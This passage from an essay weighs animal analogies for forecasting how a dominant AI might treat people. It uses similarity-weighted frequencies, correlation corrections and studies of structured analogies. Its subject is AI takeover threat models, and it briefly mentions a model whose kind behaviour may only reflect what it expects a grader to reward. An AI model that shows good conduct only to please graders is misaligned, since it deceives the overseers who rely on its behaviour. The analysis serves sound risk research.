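where *b* is the effect of the cause alone, *W* is some other feature of the situation, here the quality of the teachers, and *g* is how strongly that feature alters the effect. Two schools can differ in *W*, but they can also differ in *g*, or the cause may not operate at all in one of them. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school and harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs help.

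Usefulness seems to affect animals' welfare in this way, with *W* being how much keepers care about the animal, from 0 to 1. With invented values of −2 for *b* and 3 for *g*, more usefulness improves the life of a well-loved sheepdog by 1 and worsens the life of a chicken that nobody cares about by 2. So "useful animals do well" is true of some animals, and "useful animals do badly" is true of others. To apply either claim to people under AI, we would need to know how much the AI cared about them, and whether its care would protect useful people as a farmer's care protects useful animals.

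A forecast based on a correct account of the causes can still be wrong, because a change may alter the relations on which the account depends. Trott repeats an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained, including the poor who worked for wages. But with two crops, the first had to be harvested quickly, and landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire villagers. They then had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had kept workers loyal.

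AI could change its own relation to people in the same way. Comparing people to useful animals fits fairly well while AI needs human workers. Once AI no longer needs them, the comparison will stop fitting, and its past accuracy will not be a reason to keep using it.

#### What we can already observe

We can partly escape this circle because parts of the target case already exist. Steel recommends examining late stages that an effect has to pass through. For AI, the obvious candidate is what the system is trying to do. Usefulness, affection and competition for land can affect people only through the AI's choices, so evidence about those choices matters more than another resemblance to dogs. The tests in which a model is told that its grader prefers one thing and its makers another are an early attempt to collect such evidence. They examine today's models, so applying their results to a superintelligence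 is still extrapolation, though over a shorter distance than from a chimpanzee.

### Five rules for choosing cases

A person who still wants to reason from animals can avoid most of these problems with five rules.

1. *Fix the mapping, the outcome measure and the period before anything else.* Otherwise the argument can survive any fact. A speaker whose claim about apes fails on numbers can switch to welfare, or move the date from 1975 to today.
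2. *Choose cases by causal factor before looking at outcomes.* Suppose that 40 species competed with people for land and 12 died out, which is 30 percent. Someone who starts from memorable extinctions might collect 8 of those 12 and only 2 of the survivors, and would then report 80 percent.
3. *Include extinct and obscure species.* This guards against survivorship bias, and also against overlooking the many animals that people neither use, love nor fight.
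4. *Look for a difference that would cancel the causal link.* This is Bartha's second condition. The search should cover differences that help people as well as those that hurt them, since it is easy to stop after finding one that suits the argument.
5. *Add the strongest opposing case, and let an opponent choose it.* Two animals with different fates force the speaker to say what made the difference, which is usually the most informative part of the argument.

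The second rule is the hardest to follow because everyone already knows that dogs are thriving and chimpanzees are not. One remedy is to have one person name the causal factor and another, who does not know what the forecast is about, list the species that have it. Another is to draw the species from a list that biologists compiled for some other purpose. The IUCN Red List would work for mammals, but it covers only a small fraction of invertebrates.

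The claim that AI will treat us as people treat chimpanzees becomes more modest under these rules. Suppose AI takes the place of people, the outcome is the change in population since 1900, and the factor is competition for land. The cases should then include wolves, gorillas and the passenger pigeon, along with many smaller forest animals that nobody has compared to people. An AI might get most of its resources from space, which could cancel the effect of competition for land. An opponent might choose the mountain gorillas, which increased once people guarded them. We can then conclude only that people's numbers would probably fall if AI wanted the land they live on and nobody powerful protected them, so we need to find out whether those conditions would hold.

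### Four animals and six factors

The table compares the four most common kinds of animal on six factors that could affect how a stronger party treats a weaker one. The last column covers the same factors for AI and people.

| Factor | Dogs | Livestock | Ants | Chimpanzees | AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Large | Large | Very large | Large, but the smallest of the four | Disputed |
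| Competition for resources | Low | Low, since farmers supply the land and feed | Low, except where people build or store food | High, mainly for forest | Disputed |
| Usefulness to the stronger party | Moderate, as company and for work | High, mainly for meat, milk and eggs | Some, mostly unnoticed | Low | Known to be high now; disputed for later |
| Care from the stronger party | High for many pets | Low | Almost none | Strong from a few people | Disputed |
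| Communication | Simple commands and signals | Very limited | Almost none | Gestures and some learned signs | Known: they share human languages |
| Who shaped whom | People bred dogs | People bred livestock | Neither shaped the other | Neither shaped the other | Known for now: people make and train AI |

The entries for the animals are rough, and specialists would quibble with some. The three known entries for AI are more certain than any forecast, but two could change, because AI may start to design its own successors or stop needing human workers. How soon it stops needing them depends on progress in robotics as well as software. The third entry, communication, is the least likely to change.

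#### The capability gap

People dispute both how large the capability gap will become and whether a single scale can measure it. Barak describes a popular argument that because the human brain is about three times as big as a chimpanzee's, an AI three times "bigger" than us would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity. He adds that our ancestors improved at most skills together, but he sees no reason why AI should do the same.

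Barak supports this with a rough calculation. He assumes that the hardest skill takes 10^*X* times as much computing power to bring to the human level as the easiest, and that progress comes mostly from cheaper computing. Under Moore's law, computing power grows tenfold in about seven years, so AI would be ahead on some skills and behind on others for roughly 7*X* years. If *X* is 3, that is 21 years. But companies have also been spending far more on each new model. If computing power for training grows fourfold a year, as it roughly has for the largest models, a tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years, and the 21 years shrink to about five. Barak's point about mixed skills still holds, but the period could be much shorter than he suggested in 2023.

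#### Competition and care

AI already competes with people to some extent for land, water and electricity. The dispute is over how many resources a superintelligence would want and whether it would take them from the Earth, and the comparison with ants could not settle either question. Whether it would care about people is also disputed, because a model that behaves kindly may be responding to what it expects a grader to reward, like the late snapshot of o3 with its promises.

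#### Reading the grid

Comparing two animals that match on most rows can suggest which factors matter for a given outcome. Dogs and livestock have nearly the same entries for capability gap, competition and who shaped whom, but their welfare differs enormously. The most likely explanations are how much people care about them and what people use them for, since they differ on both. Ants and chimpanzees both benefit little from people's good will, but chimpanzees need forest that people want, and their numbers have fallen while ants remain abundant.

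The second comparison also shows that the grid needs a row for vulnerability. Ants, like mosquitoes, are tiny and breed fast, whereas a female chimpanzee typically waits about five years between births. Slow breeding might have contributed as much to the decline of chimpanzees as competition has. People are closer to chimpanzees in this respect, so the ant column is a less reliable guide to our future. Anyone who uses such a grid should expect to add rows, and should be suspicious if every new row favours the same conclusion.

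A grid also shows what a thought experiment changes. When Conitzer imagined humans devoted to serving ants, he changed the entry for care from "almost none" to "very high" and left the entry for communication the same. The ants still fared badly under most of his rules, so a high entry in one row may help little without a high entry in another. This is another reason not to judge a case by counting matches.

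The AI column does not match any of the four animals. It exceeds all of them on communication. It also reverses the pattern of dogs and livestock on who shaped whom, since the weaker party is shaping the one that may become stronger. The animals differ most from one another in competition, usefulness and care, and AI's future entries in those rows are in dispute. Someone who is confident that we will be like dogs, or like chimpanzees, has therefore already decided what those entries will be, usually without saying so.

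No animal designed the species that came to dominate it, so another animal case is unlikely to show what happens when the weaker party shaped the stronger one. Some human institutions come closer. Ajeya Cotra has suggested corporations, which people create and staff but which often pursue aims that are not a simple average of what those people want. A corporation can also become much more powerful than any of its founders. But corporations need human workers, so the comparison applies only while AI still needs us.

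## How to weight and combine the cases

Instead of relying on a single animal, we can use several and give more weight to some than others. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, explain the idea with a physician who uses records of past patients to predict how a treatment will work on a new one. Counting every past patient equally would include many who are unlike the new one, but counting only those who match in age, sex, heart condition and everything else might leave nobody. This is the reference class problem again. Billot and colleagues propose counting every patient but giving more weight to those who are more similar to the new one.

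For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the formula is

*P* = (*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

- *P* is the probability that the outcome will occur in the target case.
- *n* is the number of comparison cases.
- *y* is 1 for a case in which the outcome occurred and 0 for a case in which it did not.
- *w* is the similarity weight of a case. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing.

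If all the weights are equal, *P* is the base rate. If exact matches have a weight of 1 and all other cases 0, *P* is the base rate in the narrowest possible class. Other weights give something in between. An argument about which class is right then becomes an argument about particular numbers. This is an improvement because a critic can accept the list of cases and dispute a single weight.

### What the formula assumes

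Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two main conditions on a person's beliefs. The order of the cases must make no difference, and pooling two sets of cases must give a probability between those the sets give separately. Someone who would say 30 percent based on mammals alone and 50 percent based on birds alone must say something between 30 and 50 percent based on both. Anyone whose beliefs meet these conditions, along with some technical ones, is in effect taking a weighted average. The proof covers questions with three or more possible answers, and a companion paper by Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler covers yes-or-no questions.

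The condition on pooling can fail when people learn from the cases which similarities matter. For example, comparing dogs with wolves suggests that usefulness to people made a great difference, and someone who learns this may want to change the weights of all the other animals too. The formula doesn't allow this, because its weights are fixed.

Billot and colleagues also warn against using the formula with very few cases. With only one, it gives a probability of 0 or 100 percent, however weak the similarity. Someone who bases a forecast on chimpanzees alone makes this mistake. The formula also assigns zero probability to anything that has not happened in any of the cases, which is a serious limitation for forecasting something as new as a superintelligence.

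The theorem does not provide the weights. One option that Billot and colleagues mention is *w* = *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between a comparison case and the target. A case at distance 1 then has a weight of about 0.37 and a case at distance 3 about 0.05, so the closer case counts roughly seven times as much. But someone still has to decide how to measure distance. Treating every difference between an animal and people as equally important would repeat the mistake of counting similarities.

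Some researchers treat the choice of weights as an empirical question to be answered with past data. A physician can try several weightings on past patients and keep the one that predicts best. AI takeover has no past cases to test weightings on, so the weights have to come from an argument about causes.

### An illustration with six animals

The following example shows how the arithmetic works and is not a forecast. AI takes the role of people, and people take the role of the animals. The example covers what would happen to people if AI had as much power over them as people have over animals. It does not estimate how likely AI is to gain that power. A 1 means the outcome in the column heading occurred.

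| Case | The species survives | Numbers did not fall by more than half | Controls its own breeding and land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pet dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chickens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| US horses after 1910 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger pigeons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share with equal weights | 5/6 (83%) | 3/6 (50%) | 1/6 (17%) |

The same six animals therefore support an optimistic forecast about survival and a bleak one about control. Checking the ones and zeros makes sense before adjusting any weights, since some are much more certain than others.

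The entries for passenger pigeons, dogs and chickens are secure. The entry for chimpanzee numbers depends on the guess that about a million were alive in 1900, but the entry would hold even if that guess were well off. If 300,000 are alive today, which is the highest estimate, the population has fallen by more than half as long as it was above 600,000 in 1900.

For the horse entry, we use the fall of more than 80 percent that Yudkowsky and Soares report, but they don't name a country. American horse numbers recovered somewhat once riding became a popular hobby, though common estimates still put them below half their peak. The choice of country matters more than this recovery, because the United States replaced its working horses early and a worldwide count might show a smaller fall.

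The ant entry for numbers is the least certain, because the estimate of 20 quadrillion is for the present and nobody counted the world's ants a century ago. If ant numbers have fallen by more than half, the share in the middle column drops from 3/6 to 2/6. Ants are also thousands of species, so their 1 for survival means only that ants as a group still exist.

The last column combines control over breeding with control over habitat. Chimpanzees and passenger pigeons chose their own mates, and they score 0 only because people took much of their forest. If the column counted only breeding, the share would be 3/6 instead of 1/6.

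### What the weights express

If we keep the middle column but count chimpanzees, horses and passenger pigeons three times each, the total weight is 12. Ants, dogs and chickens make up 3 of that, so the probability falls to 3/12, or 25 percent. This weighting makes sense if you believe that AI will want the land people live on or stop needing people, and that nobody will protect people.

If dogs and chickens instead count three times each and the other four animals count once, the total weight is 10. Ants, dogs and chickens have 7 of that, so the probability is 70 percent. This weighting fits the belief that AI will keep wanting people around, for company or for something they provide. People might still not have good lives, since nearly half of the favourable weight comes from chickens.

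Both calculations use the same facts about the animals, so the gap of 45 percentage points comes entirely from what each person expects of AI. The weights also have no natural limit. If dogs and chickens counted 20 times each, the probability would be 41/44, or 93 percent. A figure this precise can make a forecast look like a finding when it is based only on a hunch.

One safeguard is to apply the reason for a weight to every case it fits. The reason for tripling dogs and chickens is that people want something from them. But people also sold passenger pigeons as meat and used horses for work until engines replaced them. Tripling all four gives 7/14, or 50 percent, which is where the example started. Someone could reply that horses after 1910 are a case of lost usefulness and should count only once, which would give 7/12, or 58 percent. Either way, much of the rise from 50 to 70 percent came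 from tripling only the useful animals that did well.

The pessimistic weighting has a similar problem, because its 25 percent figure depends on two different beliefs, and anyone who uses it has to defend both. Competition for land is a reason to triple the weight of chimpanzees and pigeons but not horses, which gives 3/10, or 30 percent. The loss of usefulness is a reason to triple the weight of horses only, which gives 3/8, or about 38 percent.

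### Six cases with the same stronger party

Humans are the stronger party in all six cases. We can learn from them how people treat different animals, but not much about how another stronger party would behave, just as interviewing six tenants of the same landlord would teach you a lot about him but not much about other landlords. If people are unusually greedy or unusually sentimental for a powerful species, all six cases will mislead us in the same direction.

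Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If any two cases have a correlation of *r*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. When *r* is 0, knowing the outcome of one case tells us nothing about another, and when *r* is 1, all the outcomes are always the same. The correction comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to be off. For *n* independent cases that each have variance *v*, the variance of the average is *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as dividing *n* by that amount.

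With *n* = 6 and *r* = 0.8, the formula gives 6/(1 + 4), so the six cases count as 1.2.

| Correlation *r* | What six cases count as | The most that any number of cases could count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column shows that with a correlation of 0.8, a thousand more animals that people have dominated would add almost no information. The correction doesn't change the 50 percent in the middle column of the example, but it makes that estimate much less reliable. The standard error, a measure of how far a share is likely to be off by chance, is about 20 percentage points for six independent cases and about 46 for 1.2, so the corrected estimate rules out very little.

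Nobody has measured *r* for animals under people, and 0.8 may be too high. If outcomes were that strongly correlated, six animals picked at random would usually share the same fate, but these six split three against three. The split is only weak evidence for a lower *r*, because these animals were chosen to include different fates.

Dependence can also be stronger between some cases than others. Suppose someone adds three more apes and codes them all as having lost more than half their numbers. The share in the middle column falls from 3/6 to 3/9, though much the same hunting and forest clearance may explain all four ape entries. A simple remedy is to count each of the four apes as a quarter of a case.

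### What relations between other species could add

To reduce the dependence between cases, we need some in which the stronger party is not human. Chimpanzees and leopards were appealing partly for this reason, because they expanded the sample from one pair to several. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* replied that the sample is "still n=1", because only humans have crossed the threshold that brings power over the whole environment.

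Cases from other species are more independent but less similar to the target. Suppose we add ten pairs of wild species to the six animals, and in nine of those pairs the weaker species kept at least half its population. If each pair counts as much as a human case, the probability rises from 50 to 75 percent. If each pair has a weight of 0.1, it rises to about 56 percent. Anyone who accepts the commenter's point should use a low weight, so adding ten pairs would change their estimate little.

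These relations are more useful for testing a causal factor than for calculating a frequency. Some ants, for example, protect aphids from ladybirds and drink the sugary liquid the aphids produce, but they also eat some of the aphids, and some ants bite off the aphids' wings. Like chickens, the aphids are protected because they are useful but lose some control over their own lives. Ants do this independently of people, so the pattern doesn't depend on anything peculiar to people. This makes it somewhat more plausible that an AI that found people useful would both protect and restrict them, but it has no bearing on whether an AI would find people useful.

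### Whether several analogies forecast better than one

Researchers have tested the use of multiple analogies on questions whose answers they could check. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. The conflicts, described in the 2004 version of the paper, included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. In that version, they also argue that people tend to find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, it relied on an analogy to Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

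Each expert received a short description of a conflict, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes. Some simply chose the outcome they expected. The others followed a fixed procedure:

1. They described as many similar conflicts as they could think of.
2. They listed the similarities and differences and rated each conflict's similarity to the target from 0 to 10.
3. They matched the outcome of each conflict to one of the possible outcomes of the target.
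4. The researchers took the outcome of the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

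The procedure did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73 percent of the time and those using structured analogies were right 57 percent of the time. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25 percent of those forecasts were correct, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

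The rule used only the closest analogy, so its results don't show that combining more analogies gives better forecasts. When Green and Armstrong used all 210 analogies instead, accuracy was 40 percent if each counted equally and 39 or 40 percent under three methods that used the similarity ratings. With only eight conflicts, the difference from the rule's 46 percent may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support weighted averages. The experts who gave several analogies may also have understood the conflicts better, although those with more years of experience in managing conflicts did slightly worse than the others.

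A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programmes, one of which gave students up to €400 towards a laptop. The procedure was simpler, with the experts making the final forecasts themselves. Analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent over unaided judgment. An anonymous survey in which experts could revise their forecasts after seeing a summary of the first round improved it by 27 percent, and a group of five experts who met to discuss their analogies improved it by 54.4 percent. That was only one group, answering five questions, and all its members were highly expert. But discussing analogies together may help people find cases that none of them would have thought of alone.

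The evidence from investment is more favourable to large sets of cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that private-equity investors did better with a reference class of past deals than with a few familiar ones. According to the consulting firm McKinsey, people who look only at the details of their own project can be too optimistic, and large capital investments often end up late and over budget. A reference class can correct this optimism.

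Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenues by combining a reference class with judgments of similarity. This method is closer to the weighting formula than Green and Armstrong's rule is. It produced better forecasts than regression models, which predict from measured features. Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that people saw only a film's poster and a one- or two-line description before rating it against 40 other films.

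Success with films may not carry over to AI takeover. The researchers compared films with other films, made by different people for different audiences, so the cases were much less dependent on one another than six cases of animals dominated by humans. Raters could also see what sort of film they were judging, whereas nobody can yet observe a superintelligence and rate how closely its relation to people resembles the one between people and dogs. And researchers could check the forecasts against box-office results and discard a method that failed. The conflict study is closer to AI takeover because it had few cases and unusual situations. But both sides were human, and structured analogies were wrong more than half the time even though the experts had a short list of outcomes that included the right one.

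### Reporting the result

Since the weights are so uncertain, a single percentage is misleading. It is better to give the lowest and highest results that defensible weights produce. A weight is defensible if the person proposing it can give a causal reason for it without referring to how the animal fared, and has applied that reason to all the cases. People will still disagree, so the range should include the results from weights that informed opponents would choose.

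Suppose they agree that no animal in the example should count more than three times as much as another. The lowest result comes from giving every animal with a 0 a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1, and the highest comes from the reverse.

| Outcome measure | Equal weights | Range | Weight that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species survives | 83% | 63–94% | Passenger pigeons |
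| Numbers did not fall by more than half | 50% | 25–75% | All six equally |
| Controls its own breeding and land | 17% | 6–38% | Ants |

Starting from equal weights and tripling one animal's weight at a time shows which weight matters most. Tripling the weight on ants raises the figure for control from 17 to 38 percent, while tripling any other lowers it to about 13 percent. The figure for control therefore depends mainly on whether people under AI would be like ants, which keep control because people mostly have no reason to interfere with them. The figure for numbers moves by 12.5 percentage points when any one animal's weight is tripled, but by about 17 when the uncertain entry for ants changes from 1 to 0, so a report should mention doubtful entries as well as weights.

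Billot and colleagues suggest using a figure like this as a starting point and updating it on later evidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose that tests on an AI give a result that is four times as likely in a world where human numbers hold up as in one where they collapse. A starting probability of 25 percent that they hold up (odds of 1 to 3) becomes 57 percent (odds of 4 to 3), and a starting probability of 75 percent becomes 92 percent. The range narrows from 50 percentage points to 35, even though nobody has settled the argument about animals. Someone who has already used those tests to give dogs a higher weight cannot also use them to update the result, because that would count the same evidence twice.

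Without such evidence, the example supports only a broad estimate, between 25 and 75 percent, of the chance that human numbers would fall by no more than half under a dominant AI. The six cases may provide little more evidence than one, and the entry for ants is partly a guess. The estimate depends mainly on whether AI would want people around or want the resources they live on.
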